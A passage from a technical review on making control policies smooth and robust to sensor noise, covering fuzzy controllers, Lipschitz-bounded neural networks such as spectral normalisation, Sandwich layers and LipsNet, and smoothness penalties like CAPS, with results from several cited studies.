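| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If "and" is the product, the controller interpolates linearly along each input while the other is held fixed. Adjacent outputs in a column differ by at most 1, so the slope with respect to position is at most 1/0.2, or 5 per metre. Adjacent outputs in a row also differ by at most 1, which limits the slope with respect to speed to 1/0.5, or 2 per m/s. The worst-case change in the action is the sum of the two effects:

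$$|\Delta u| \le 5\,|\Delta x| + 2\,|\Delta v|.$$

Errors of 0.05 m in position and 0.1 m/s in speed can together change the action by up to 0.45. If the inputs are scaled so that the action's slope with respect to each input is at most L, the Jacobian norm for n inputs can be as large as L√n.

These limits don't hold if "and" is the minimum, because the firing strengths then don't add up to 1 and dividing by their sum changes the slopes. Suppose the table's outputs are −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right at every speed, so that speed should make no difference. But when the speed is halfway between two peaks, the slope with respect to position just beside the centre line is 10 per metre, twice what it is with the product.

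### The boundary layer in sliding-mode control

Control engineers also arrived at this ramp through sliding-mode control. The designer chooses a quantity that should be zero, often a combination of the error and its rate of change, and the controller pushes it towards zero at full strength from either side. This handles unknown disturbances well but causes chattering when there are delays or sensor noise. The usual remedy is a boundary layer, a band of half-width φ around zero in which the action changes linearly instead of jumping.

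In the steering example, the quantity is the position x. Inside the boundary layer the action is x/φ, and outside the layer it is +1 or −1. With φ = 0.2 m, the slope inside the layer is 1/φ = 5 per metre, and the action exactly equals the output of the three fuzzy rules as far out as their triangles extend.

The cost is a lasting error when something keeps pushing the system. Suppose full steering moves the car sideways at K = 0.5 m/s, and a crosswind pushes it right at d = 0.1 m/s. Inside the layer,

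$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{K}{\phi}\,x + d,$$

which settles at x = φd/K, or 0.04 m to the right. An ideal switch, with no delay or noise, would hold the car on the line. With the noisy sensor the threshold rule also leaves an average offset, but only of a little over 1 cm.

Narrowing the layer reduces the offset but steepens the response. The offset times the slope always equals d/K, here 0.2, so halving the offset doubles the slope and passes on twice as much sensor noise. An integral term, which responds to the accumulated error, removes the offset in a steady wind but not in gusts.

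If the controlled quantity is s = de/dt + λe, where e is the tracking error, keeping s within ±φ only guarantees that e ends up within ±φ/λ. The fuzzy version has the same limitation because a controller with a finite slope needs some error before it produces a correction.

### When the output jumps

Fuzzy controllers can also have discontinuous outputs. *On the Characteristic Functions of Fuzzy Systems* (Teodorescu, 2013) proves that a Takagi–Sugeno controller with one input, constant outputs and continuous membership functions is continuous wherever at least one rule fires. This is because its output is a weighted average, which divides one sum of continuous functions by another, and the denominator is positive there. *On the Continuity of Type-1 and Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Logic Systems* (Wu and Mendel, 2011) shows that for ordinary fuzzy systems, continuity is equivalent to universal approximation,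 the ability of a family of functions to match any continuous function as closely as required.

Neighbouring sets must overlap, not just touch, for some rule to fire at every input. Suppose the "centre" triangle covers −0.1 to 0.1 m and the "right" triangle covers 0.1 to 0.3 m. Just left of 0.1 m only the centre rule fires and the action is 0, while just right of it only the right rule fires and the action is 1. When a rule fires alone, the division cancels its firing strength, so it has full effect however weakly it fires. The action therefore jumps even though the membership functions are continuous, and it is undefined at exactly 0.1 m, where neither rule fires.

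A membership function with a sharp edge also makes the action jump. If membership in "right" switches from 0 to 1 at 0.1 m while membership in "centre" is 0.5, the action jumps from 0 to 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

No rule fires beyond the outermost sets. The steering triangles end at 0.4 m, so for a car 0.41 m off the line the controller computes 0/0. Programmers often add a tiny number to the denominator to prevent the division error, but this makes the action 0 when no rule fires. The controller then steers back at full strength at 0.39 m but not at all at 0.41 m. Its output is still continuous, but the slope at the edge is very steep. It is safer to give the outer sets "shoulders", which keep the membership at 1 all the way out, or to specify a fallback action. Deciding what the controller should do with inputs so far from any its designer considered is a problem of distribution shift.

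Gaussian sets avoid the division by zero but can produce a wrong action far from their centres, where the widest set dominates. If "centre" has a width of 0.15 m and "right" a width of 0.1 m, the action is about 0.83 at 0.4 m, 0.5 at 0.6 m and almost zero at 1 m, so the controller steers the car back less as it drifts further out.

### Type-2 sets and noisy readings

An engineer may be unsure about the membership function itself. An interval type-2 fuzzy set handles this by giving each input a range of degrees, between a lower and an upper membership function, instead of the single degree given by the ordinary (type-1) sets described so far. In a common method, the controller finds the smallest and largest weighted averages that the resulting ranges of firing strengths can produce, and outputs the midpoint.

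Using the midpoint of the possible weighted averages as the action can create jumps even when both membership functions are continuous. Suppose the centre rule, with output 0, can have any strength from 0 to 0.3, and the right rule, with output 1, any strength from 0 to 0.01. The average is 0 if only the centre rule has nonzero strength and 1 if only the right rule does, so the midpoint is 0.5. If the car moves slightly and the upper limit for the right rule drops to 0, the only possible average is 0, and the action jumps from 0.5 to 0.

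In 2019, Wu and Mendel used three two-input fuzzy systems to show how gaps in the coverage of membership functions can make the output discontinuous. The output was continuous when the lower membership functions covered the whole range of both inputs. When the upper functions covered both ranges but the lower functions left gaps in one, the output jumped at four values of that input. When both the upper and lower functions left gaps, some input regions also had no output. In a 2011 paper, Wu and Mendel gave continuity conditions for six ways of computing the output and noted that a designer may want a discontinuous controller, for example to switch between operating modes.

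Wu and Mendel advise designing the best possible type-1 controller and moving to type-2 only if it isn't good enough. They argue that type-2 sets are the right model for uncertainty about membership functions and have performed better in many applications, but neither claim implies a smoother output.

For very noisy measurements, they suggest treating the reading as a fuzzy set too, with its peak at the measured value, and compare this to filtering the input. In the steering example, it is a weak filter. If the reading becomes a triangle that extends 0.1 m to each side, and its degree in each set is the height at which the two triangles cross, the slope at the centre line falls from 5 to 4 per metre but rises to about 6 just inside 0.1 m. The controller also still uses one reading at a time, so it cannot average errors across readings.

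### Rules learned from data

Fuzzy rules are now often learned from data instead of taken from human operators. A popular training method, ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system), fits a Takagi–Sugeno system to examples of inputs and correct outputs. When the membership functions are held fixed, the output is linear in the coefficients of the rules' formulas, so least squares finds the best coefficients directly. Gradient descent then adjusts the membership functions, and the two steps alternate.

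In control, the correct action for each input is often unknown. For such cases, Wu and Mendel recommend evolutionary search, which tries many parameter settings and keeps variations of the best. Fuzzy reinforcement learning learns from rewards instead. In a common version, each rule has several candidate actions, each with an estimated value. The algorithm selects one candidate for each rule, usually the one with the highest value, and the controller outputs the weighted average of the selected candidates. After receiving the reward, the algorithm adjusts the value of each selected candidate in proportion to its rule's share of the total firing strength.

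Fixed triangular sets limit how steep the trained controller can become. If every output must lie between −1 and 1 and the peaks stay 0.2 m apart, the slope cannot exceed 2/0.2, or 10 per metre, however badly training goes. A reward with no action cost may still push every rule's output to a limit, but the controller moves between those limits along a ramp. This protection disappears if training can also move the peaks closer together, as ANFIS can. Linear formulas weaken it too, because the slope then includes the formulas' own coefficients:

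$$\frac{du}{dx} = (1-m)\,p_1 + m\,p_2 + \frac{z_2(x)-z_1(x)}{c_2-c_1},$$

where m is the membership degree in the second set, and p₁ and p₂ are the slopes of the two formulas. Nothing in an ordinary least-squares fit keeps p₁ and p₂ small.

*Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, August 2026) compared a hand-written Mamdani system with a fitted Takagi–Sugeno one. Both systems estimated how far a drone should turn to face a ground vehicle. An object detector drew a box around the vehicle in each camera image, and the inputs were the box's horizontal position, area and ratio of height to width. Each input had three fuzzy sets, so each system had 27 rules. The Mamdani rules called for a left turn when the target was on the left, and a sharper one if the box was large or tall. Least squares set all 108 coefficients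 in the Takagi–Sugeno system.

Ahmari and colleagues used 6,169 images, with the true angle measured by a motion-capture system. They split the images at random five times, using 70% for training and the rest for testing. They also fitted several standard regression methods to the same three inputs.

| Method | Average error | Largest error | Within 1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamdani | 4.04° | 9.33° | 17.3% |
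| Takagi–Sugeno | 0.14° | 1.25° | 99.7% |
| Linear regression | 0.67° | 5.44° | 78.3% |
| Small neural network | 0.49° | 2.33° | 87.6% |
| Random forest | 0.12° | 1.40° | 99.6% |

The Takagi–Sugeno system's average error was about 29 times smaller than the Mamdani system's. The Takagi–Sugeno system was also about 170 times faster per image, because the Mamdani system computed a centre of gravity over 1,201 grid points. The Mamdani system was slightly better only at turning towards the target's side of the image, which it did in 91.2% of cases, compared with 90.3% for the Takagi–Sugeno system.

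Fitting the rules to data probably accounts for much of the difference in accuracy that Ahmari and colleagues attribute to the form of the rules' conclusions. They compared untuned rules with rules fitted to thousands of examples. Plain linear regression, with only four coefficients, had a sixth of the Mamdani system's average error. Including a Mamdani system with fitted outputs would have separated the effect of fitting from the effect of the conclusions' form.

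The errors may also be too low, because the random split can put nearly identical images from the same drive into both the training and the test set. Neither system controlled the drone, which stayed still while the vehicle moved, so the results don't show how much the commands would jitter in flight. The slopes of the fitted rules would give some indication, but Ahmari and colleagues don't report them.

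Fuzzy sets can also connect a controller to a planner that works with discrete facts. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated care robot that delivers food and medication in a home. Fuzzy maps turn continuous estimates of the robot's state into quantities the planner can use. Because the maps are gradual, a learning algorithm can compute derivatives through the planner and controller together, which a hard threshold would prevent.

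### Is it only interpolation?

Critics have long objected that fuzzy control is just interpolation. This is true for constant outputs and triangular sets. The three steering rules are equivalent to a table with three entries and straight lines between them, and an engineer who had never heard of fuzzy sets could write the same program.

Defenders can reply that the method's value lies in where the table comes from. Mamdani and Assilian turned an operator's spoken rules into a working controller, and an operator can read such rules and correct them. Wu and Mendel go further and conjecture that fuzzy systems outperform sharp rules because overlapping sets divide the input space into more regions, each with its own response. The drone results give little evidence that fuzziness itself improves accuracy, since a random forest, which uses sharp thresholds, did about as well as the Takagi–Sugeno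 system on the same inputs. The fitted system is also harder to defend as readable, because few people could check its 108 coefficients by eye.

The growth of the rule table is a more serious practical problem. A full table with m sets for each of n inputs has mⁿ rules, so two inputs need 9 rules with three sets each and 81 with nine. Wu and Mendel advise using at most seven sets per input, partly to keep the rules understandable, but this doesn't help much when there are many inputs. A walking robot with 30 sensor readings and three sets for each would need about 200 trillion rules.

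One way to keep the rule table small is to reduce the number of inputs, as Ahmari and colleagues did by replacing each camera image with three numbers. The controller then depends on the detector that produces those numbers, and if the detector's bounding box jumps, the command jumps too. Another way is to write rules only for regions where training data exist, but with triangular fuzzy sets this leaves regions where no rule fires.

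A designer can also chain small tables together. Ten inputs with three sets each need 59,049 rules in a single table, but only 81 in a chain of nine two-input tables, where each table after the first combines the previous table's output with one new input. But the intermediate outputs may not mean anything to a person, and the slopes multiply along the chain. If each table can double a change in its input, a small error in the first reading can be 512 times as large in the final output.

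## Neural networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

An input error can grow at each layer of a neural network, just as it can at each step in a chain of rule tables. Limiting the growth at every layer limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This limit comes from the network's structure, so it holds for every input, whereas a penalty on steep gradients during training acts only on the sampled inputs.

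### The product of the layer norms

In a standard feedforward network, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds constants b, and applies an activation function σ to each component:

$$z_{k+1} = \sigma(W_k z_k + b_k).$$

The last layer usually has no activation. Suppose two different inputs pass through the network. The constants b cancel in the difference between them. The matrix stretches that difference by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Common activations, such as tanh and ReLU (which outputs the larger of its input and zero), have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never enlarge a difference. For a network with L layers, this gives

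$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le \|W_L\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The product of the norms is quick to compute and always valid, but it is usually too large. A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value exactly:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has norm √2, so the bound is 2. The true constant is 1, because the slope of |x| is 1 or −1. When x rises from 1 to 1.1, the first matrix changes its two outputs by +0.1 and −0.1, a change of length 0.14. But the second output is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and only the first change reaches the sum. The product bound multiplies the worst cases of the two layers, which can't happen together in this network.

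The error compounds with depth. Ten absolute-value networks in a row still compute |x|, but their combined bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) notes the same problem for policy networks and finds that a bound based on the Jacobian near the current observation is often much tighter.

A tighter global bound accounts for how neighbouring layers fit together. It uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimization in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. For the absolute-value network, the method certifies K as a bound if some number λ satisfies 1/K ≤ λ ≤ K. The smallest such K is 1, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses this method to bound a learned heating and cooling controller. But Wang and Manchester (2023) point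 out in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that the calculation is practical only for fairly small networks, and that enforcing the condition during training becomes a bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Every layer then has norm 1, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying the output by K makes this bound K.

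During training, the program has to estimate the largest singular value of each matrix, usually with a few matrix multiplications per step, and the bound is only as accurate as that estimate. After training, the program can store the divided weights, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

The larger drawback is that spectral normalisation restricts the functions a network can represent. With one hidden ReLU layer and a Lipschitz bound of 1, the steepest multiple of |x| that the network can compute is ½|x|, however many hidden units it has. If unit i has input weight wᵢ and output weight aᵢ, it contributes a slope of aᵢwᵢ wherever it is active. To compute c|x|, the network needs a slope of c on the far right and −c on the far left. Different units are active at each end, so the sum of |aᵢwᵢ| must be at least 2c. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most ‖a‖‖w‖, which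 is 1. Therefore c is at most ½, which is half the slope that the Lipschitz bound permits.

Some researchers normalise only the output layer. This doesn't bound the network's Lipschitz constant, because the earlier layers can still stretch their inputs by any amount. Christmann and colleagues tested this version because earlier work had reported much better performance with it. It performed worse and trained less stably, so they left it out of their later combinations of methods.

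### Sandwich layers

One way to waste less of the bound is to make every weight matrix orthogonal, so that it neither stretches nor shrinks any vector. The Cayley transform does this for a square matrix P of unconstrained numbers:

$$A = P-P^{\mathsf T}, \qquad W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

A training program can adjust P freely, and W stays orthogonal. For two inputs, W is a rotation. But this method treats each matrix separately from the activation that follows it.

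The Sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced, places the activation between two linked matrices:

$$g(x)=\sqrt2\,A^{\mathsf T}\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx+b\big), \qquad AA^{\mathsf T}+BB^{\mathsf T}=I.$$

Here, a version of the Cayley transform produces the matrices A and B together, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that rescales each hidden unit.

A short argument shows that the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For any two inputs, the activation multiplies the difference at each hidden unit by some factor between 0 and 1. Let J be the diagonal matrix of those factors. Diagonal matrices can change places, so Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ cancel, and an input change Δx produces an output change of 2AᵀJBΔx. Now consider

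$$M=\begin{pmatrix}A&B\end{pmatrix}^{\mathsf T}J\begin{pmatrix}A&B\end{pmatrix}.$$

All eigenvalues of M lie between 0 and 1, so M − ½I stretches no vector by more than a factor of ½. Subtracting ½I doesn't change the off-diagonal block AᵀJB, so AᵀJB also stretches vectors by a factor of at most ½, and 2AᵀJB by at most 1.

The absolute value is a Sandwich layer with A = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2, B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2 and Ψ = I. The two weight matrices still have norms of √2, but the layer's guaranteed Lipschitz bound is 1, which is also its actual constant. Wang and Manchester prove more generally that their construction can produce every network that satisfies the semidefinite condition, and no others. Multiplying both the input and the output of a chain of such layers by √K gives a bound of K.

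Sandwich layers take more computation to train, because the program must invert a matrix for each layer at every update. For convolutional layers, the usual choice for images, it must compute Fourier transforms and invert many matrices. After training, the designer can multiply out the matrices and run the result as an ordinary network.

A known Lipschitz constant is also useful in stability proofs. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) uses another kind of bounded network, called LipNet, to make a robot behave like a reference model. This method relies on choosing the constant in advance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) requires a network whose output is zero at the target state. Subtracting the network's output at the target achieves this without changing the bound.

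### Tests on a pendulum and on Pong

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares bounded and unconstrained policies on two simulated tasks. In the first, a motor with limited torque had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The reward penalized the angle, the speed and, very slightly, the torque. Barbara and colleagues trained ten policies of each kind with PPO and tested each on 1,024 random starting positions. The bounded networks had Sandwich layers with 21 units, and the unconstrained ones had layers with 32, to keep the number of parameters similar. They tuned the training settings only for the unconstrained networks, which if anything favours them.

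The unconstrained policy had a return of −153 and the policy with a bound of 4 had a return of −157, a negligible loss. But the unconstrained policy had sharp decision boundaries where the torque changed sign and, unlike the bounded policy, could not hold the pendulum upright when its observations arrived 0.1 s (two time steps) late. It also lost control under an adversarial attack, in which an optimization program chose small input errors to do as much damage as possible, while the bounded policy wobbled slightly around the upright position.

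The effect of the delay is consistent with the simple unstable system described earlier, whose deviation grows by 20% per step. Without delay, any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilises it. If the reading is two steps old, the gain must lie between 0.2 and about 0.57. The delay lowers only the upper limit, so a lower gain leaves more room for error until it is too low to stabilise the system. The pendulum also had a lower limit, since performance suffered when Barbara and colleagues reduced the Lipschitz bound from 4 to 3.

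The second task was the video game Pong, where the policy receives greyscale images and chooses paddle movements. Scores range from −21 to 21. Barbara and colleagues trained four policies for each setting and searched for the smallest disturbance that made a policy lose. They also estimated the Lipschitz constant from below by searching for the steepest response.

| Network | Bound | Steepest response found | Score | Random noise needed to beat it | Attack size needed to beat it |
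|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

The Sandwich policy with a bound of 10 scored almost as well as the unconstrained policy. It withstood attacks more than ten times as large as those that defeated the unconstrained policy, but less than twice as much random noise. The random-noise comparison is the relevant one for ordinary sensor errors. The attacks were designed to change the network's output in each frame, without regard to the score, so a better-designed attack might succeed at a smaller size.

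Spectral normalisation never produced a winning policy with a bound of 20 or less. The Sandwich policy with a bound of 10 won easily at a similar measured steepness, so too little steepness can't fully explain the failures. Barbara and colleagues conclude that normalising each layer separately excludes the policies that would play well. Slow training may also have contributed, since spectrally normalised networks learned much more slowly than unconstrained ones, even with looser bounds.

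A tight bound also slowed the Sandwich networks' training. With a bound of 5, they scored about 2.6 points less than the unconstrained policies, although Barbara and colleagues suspect longer training would have narrowed the gap. The researchers did not test any real robots.

### Copying demonstrations with a global bound

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on recorded pairs of states and expert actions, without a reward. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies a global Lipschitz bound to such policies and proves a theorem relating the size of observation errors to the drop in return.

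Let V(s) be the total future reward expected from state s, where a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its value. Let V_noise(s) be the same total when each observation may be wrong by up to ε, in the most damaging direction. If the policy has Lipschitz constant K and ε is small enough, then

$$\max_s\,\big[V(s)-V_{\text{noise}}(s)\big] \le \alpha K\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(L_r+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}L_P\right).$$

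R_max is the largest reward per step, and L_r and L_P limit how fast the reward and the next-state probabilities change with the action. An observation error of ε changes the action by at most Kε. This lowers the immediate reward by at most L_rKε and shifts the next-state probabilities by at most L_PKε, which can affect future rewards worth up to R_max/(1 − γ). Summing these losses over time, with discounting, gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

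The guarantee is numerically weak. With γ = 0.99 and the other constants equal to 1, α is 10,000, but the total reward cannot exceed 100. The theorem is therefore informative only if Kε is below 0.01. For a policy with K = 5, the observation error would have to be below 0.002.

The formula also assumes that a slightly different action changes the next-state probabilities only slightly. In a deterministic simulator, a slightly different action leads with certainty to a different state, so the two probability distributions don't overlap and L_P is infinite. The formula therefore doesn't apply to the three walking tasks that Wu and colleagues used, because their simulator is deterministic. Where L_P is finite, its value still has to be found. The HVAC study estimated similar constants from recorded simulator runs by taking the largest ratio of state change to action change among comparable pairs.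 Such an estimate can miss steeper responses that the recordings don't contain.

For policies that choose actions at random, Wu and colleagues give a version of their theorem without L_P, in which α = R_max/(1 − γ)². It applies to CartPole, where the policy balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The network scores each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With a bound of 10 and errors of 0.1, their inequality allows the probabilities to shift by 2, although the largest possible shift on that scale is 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves a tighter limit on softmax that reduces the figure to 0.5. With γ = 0.99, however, the theorem would still allow a loss of 5,000, although the largest possible loss is 100.

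Wu and colleagues gave each layer of the policy networks an adjustable limit on its norm and penalized the product of the limits when it exceeded a chosen target. They trained experts by reinforcement learning, recorded 100 runs from each, and trained four copies per method. The "worst" column below shows the lowest average return under random errors and two kinds of attack. Errors were up to 0.1 in CartPole and up to 0.03 in the other tasks.

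| Task (target bound) | Policy | No noise | Random noise | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (50) | Ordinary | 3340 | 2087 | 889 |
| Hopper (50) | Bounded | 3330 | 2647 | 1094 |
| Walker (30) | Ordinary | 4378 | 4370 | 1394 |
| Walker (30) | Bounded | 4370 | 4368 | 2268 |
| Humanoid (5) | Ordinary | 5399 | 5244 | 2348 |
| Humanoid (5) | Bounded | 5313 | 5313 | 3548 |
| CartPole (10) | Ordinary | 483 | 480 | 186 |
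| CartPole (10) | Bounded | 473 | 474 | 207 |

The bound lowered the noise-free return by at most about 2% and improved the worst result on every task. Under random noise, it clearly helped only on Hopper, because the noise barely reduced the ordinary policies' returns on the other three tasks. Returns also varied widely between episodes. On Walker, the standard deviation of the worst result was over 1,500 for both policies.

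Some of the target bounds were also very loose. On Hopper, a bound of 50 and an error of 0.03 allow each action component to move by 1.5, three quarters of its range from −1 to 1. The actual policy was probably much less steep than the bound allowed. Wu and colleagues measured only returns, so the experiments don't show whether the bound made the actions smoother.

### Units and norms

The effect of a Lipschitz bound depends on the units of the inputs. If a steering network has a bound of 5 and receives the car's position in metres, a position error of 0.05 m can change the action by at most 0.25. With the position in centimetres, the same error is 5 units, so the same bound allows a change of 25. With the position in kilometres, even a 1 m change in position could alter the action by at most 0.005, so the network could hardly steer in response to the car's position.

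With several inputs, the designer has to decide how many metres count as much as one radian. The usual way is to divide each input by a typical size before it enters the network. If D is the diagonal matrix of these scale factors and the network has a bound of K, the complete policy satisfies

$$\|\Delta a\| \le K\,\|D\,\Delta x\|.$$

Two natural ways to scale the inputs give quite different controllers. For example, if position varies by 0.5 m and heading by 0.5 radians in normal driving, with sensor errors of 0.05 m and 0.005 radians, dividing each input by its normal variation and setting K = 4 permits slopes of up to 8 per metre and 8 per radian. Dividing by the sensor error instead and setting K = 0.4 also permits up to 8 per metre, but up to 80 per radian. The second scaling lets the controller respond strongly to the accurate heading sensor while limiting its response to the noisier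 position sensor.

Many reinforcement learning programs automatically divide each input by its standard deviation during training. If an input hardly varied, the output can then change much faster with the raw input than the network's Lipschitz bound suggests. On a nearly flat test track, for example, the measured road tilt might have a standard deviation of only 0.001. The program then multiplies every tilt reading by 1,000, so a network with a bound of 2 can have a slope of 2,000 with respect to the actual tilt. A sensor error of 0.01 could move the steering from one limit to the other. Setting a minimum value for the divisor prevents this.

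*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier Lipschitz-constrained humanoid controllers usually had the same limit in every direction, because they were mainly meant to reduce oscillation. A robot may need to respond quickly to a loss of balance and only gently to a push on its arm, which calls for different limits.

The choice of norm also matters, especially for images. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and the infinity norm is the largest single error. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, an error of 0.01 in every pixel has an infinity norm of 0.01 but a Euclidean norm of 0.84. A Lipschitz bound of 10 in the Euclidean norm therefore allows the output to change by up to 8.4, although no pixel has changed noticeably.

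Converting between norms also loosens a bound. Wu and colleagues bound each layer in the infinity norm and multiply by the number of action components to get a Euclidean limit on the action. Multiplying by the square root of that number would be enough. For a humanoid with 17 action components, this would reduce the factor from 17 to about 4.

### One constant for every situation

A car that must go from no braking to full braking as the gap to an obstacle shrinks from 12 m to 10 m needs a controller with a slope of 0.5 per metre. The car has no reason to brake at 60 m, but a global Lipschitz bound of 0.5 would still let a 1 m distance error there change the braking by half its range. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would limit that change to a twentieth of the range, but a car that began braking at 12 m would then reach only a tenth of full braking at 10 m. It would have to start at 30 m to brake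 fully by 10 m.

A single bound must be high enough for the fastest response the task needs, so it gives little protection elsewhere. Kwak and Hwang (2026) argue in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* that a global constraint can therefore keep a policy from reaching the best solution. The calculated bound is also loose, which makes the problem worse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* that training with a loose global bound tends to constrain a network too much and reduce its accuracy.

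The steepness a policy needs also varies between tasks. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) measured the Lipschitz constants of policies trained on demonstrations, at states where the choice of action was critical. The constants averaged between 0.2 and 1.3 for pushing a T-shaped block, and between 11 and 15 for a set of kitchen tasks. Differences in scaling may account for part of that gap, but a limit copied from the block-pushing task would probably have ruled out every policy trained on the kitchen tasks.

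*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* calculates a separate Lipschitz bound for each region of inputs, much faster than earlier methods. Its bounds are close to the exact Jacobian norm when the region is small. They help an engineer check a finished policy, but training also requires a way to decide how steep the policy should be in each region.

LipsNet, a network that Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns that limit along with the policy. An ordinary network f computes a preliminary action, and a second, smaller network computes a limit K(x) for the current observation. The output is

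$$y = K(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{\|J_f(x)\|+\varepsilon},$$

where J_f is the Jacobian of f and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the Jacobian norm gives the preliminary action a slope of about 1, and multiplying by K(x) sets the slope to the learned limit. A training penalty keeps K(x) low unless a steeper response earns enough extra reward. In the braking example, K could be near zero at 60 m and rise to 0.5 at 12 m.

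K(x) is not a strict bound, however. With one input and one output, a positive slope f′ and a negligible ε, the slope of the output is

$$\frac{dy}{dx}=K\left(1-\frac{f\,f''}{(f')^2}\right)+K'\,\frac{f}{f'}.$$

The slope is exactly K where f is zero, and also where K is constant and f has no curvature. Elsewhere it usually differs from K. With ReLU activations, the output can jump. Suppose f(x) = x up to x = 1 and has a slope of 3 after that. If K = 1, the output is 1 just before that point and 1/3 just after it, because the divisor triples. Christmann and colleagues used ELU, a rounded form of ReLU that avoids such jumps, but the formula above still applies. They also found that the published code allowed K(x) to be negative, which would reverse the action. Song and colleagues have since corrected it.

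LipsNet also needs the Jacobian each time it computes an action. The standard method takes one backward pass through the network for each action component, so a four-legged robot with twelve motors needs twelve. Kwak and Hwang list extra computation when the network is in use as a drawback of architectural methods. Engineers can avoid it for spectral normalisation and Sandwich layers by storing the final weights, but not for LipsNet, because its divisor depends on the observation.

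Song and colleagues report much smoother actions and better noise robustness than with an ordinary network. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* applies the same normalisation and learned limit to walking robots. In the benchmark by Christmann and colleagues, which included a real four-legged robot, the best method combined LipsNet with a training penalty on action differences. It improved smoothness by 26.8% over the baseline and reduced performance by at most 2.8%. The weight of the penalty on K(x) also needed tuning, and ranged from 0.1 on the standard tasks to 0.00001 for a robot hand. In 2025, Song and colleagues replaced this design with LipsNet++, which filters the observations and penalises the Jacobian during training.

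## Training penalties on differences between actions

A bounded network limits how steeply its output can change at every input. A training penalty instead adds a term to the policy's loss, the quantity that training minimises, without changing the network's structure. The term grows when the policy gives different actions for two similar inputs, so training balances smoothness against the return. The finished policy runs as fast as one trained without the penalty.

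Engineers often penalise abrupt actions in the reward rather than in the loss, but the penalty then affects the policy only through the estimated return. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier reports that reward penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse. A penalty in the loss is a known function of the network's weights, so the training program can differentiate it directly. The main choice in designing one is which pairs of inputs to compare actions for.

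### Successive states and random neighbours

Mysore and colleagues introduced CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness) in 2020. It compares the action at each state s_t with the action at the next state and with the action at a random neighbour s̄:

$$L_T=\|\mu(s_t)-\mu(s_{t+1})\|, \qquad L_S=\|\mu(s_t)-\mu(\bar s)\|, \qquad \bar s\sim N(s_t,\sigma^2 I).$$

Training minimises the usual loss plus λ_T L_T + λ_S L_S, where λ_T and λ_S weight the two penalties. The designer bases σ on the expected sensor noise.

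If the policy is nearly linear over such short distances, L_T is about ‖J Δs‖, where J is the Jacobian and Δs is the change in state over one time step. The average of L_S² is about σ²‖J‖_F², where ‖J‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries of J. The temporal term therefore reduces sensitivity only along the path the states follow, while the spatial term reduces it in every direction. For the earlier steering rule 2x + 40c, trained on a flat track, only the spatial term penalises the hidden sensitivity to tilt.

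The penalty's effect also depends on whether the loss squares the distance. If an action rises from 0 to 1, the plain distances between successive actions add up to 1 whether the rise takes one step or ten. The squared distances add up to 1 for a single jump but 0.1 for ten equal steps. CAPS uses plain distances, which penalise reversals but not the abruptness of a single change. Several later methods use squares.

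Mysore and colleagues trained eleven agents for each combination of four algorithms and four simulated tasks. CAPS lowered the average smoothness score in all 16 combinations, by between 6% and 87%. The average return rose with every algorithm on the four-legged Ant but fell with three of the four on the pendulum. The drone policies described earlier that drew 4.86 amperes were also trained with CAPS, and their smoothness score was 96% lower than Neuroflight's.

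### Neighbourhoods scaled to the motion

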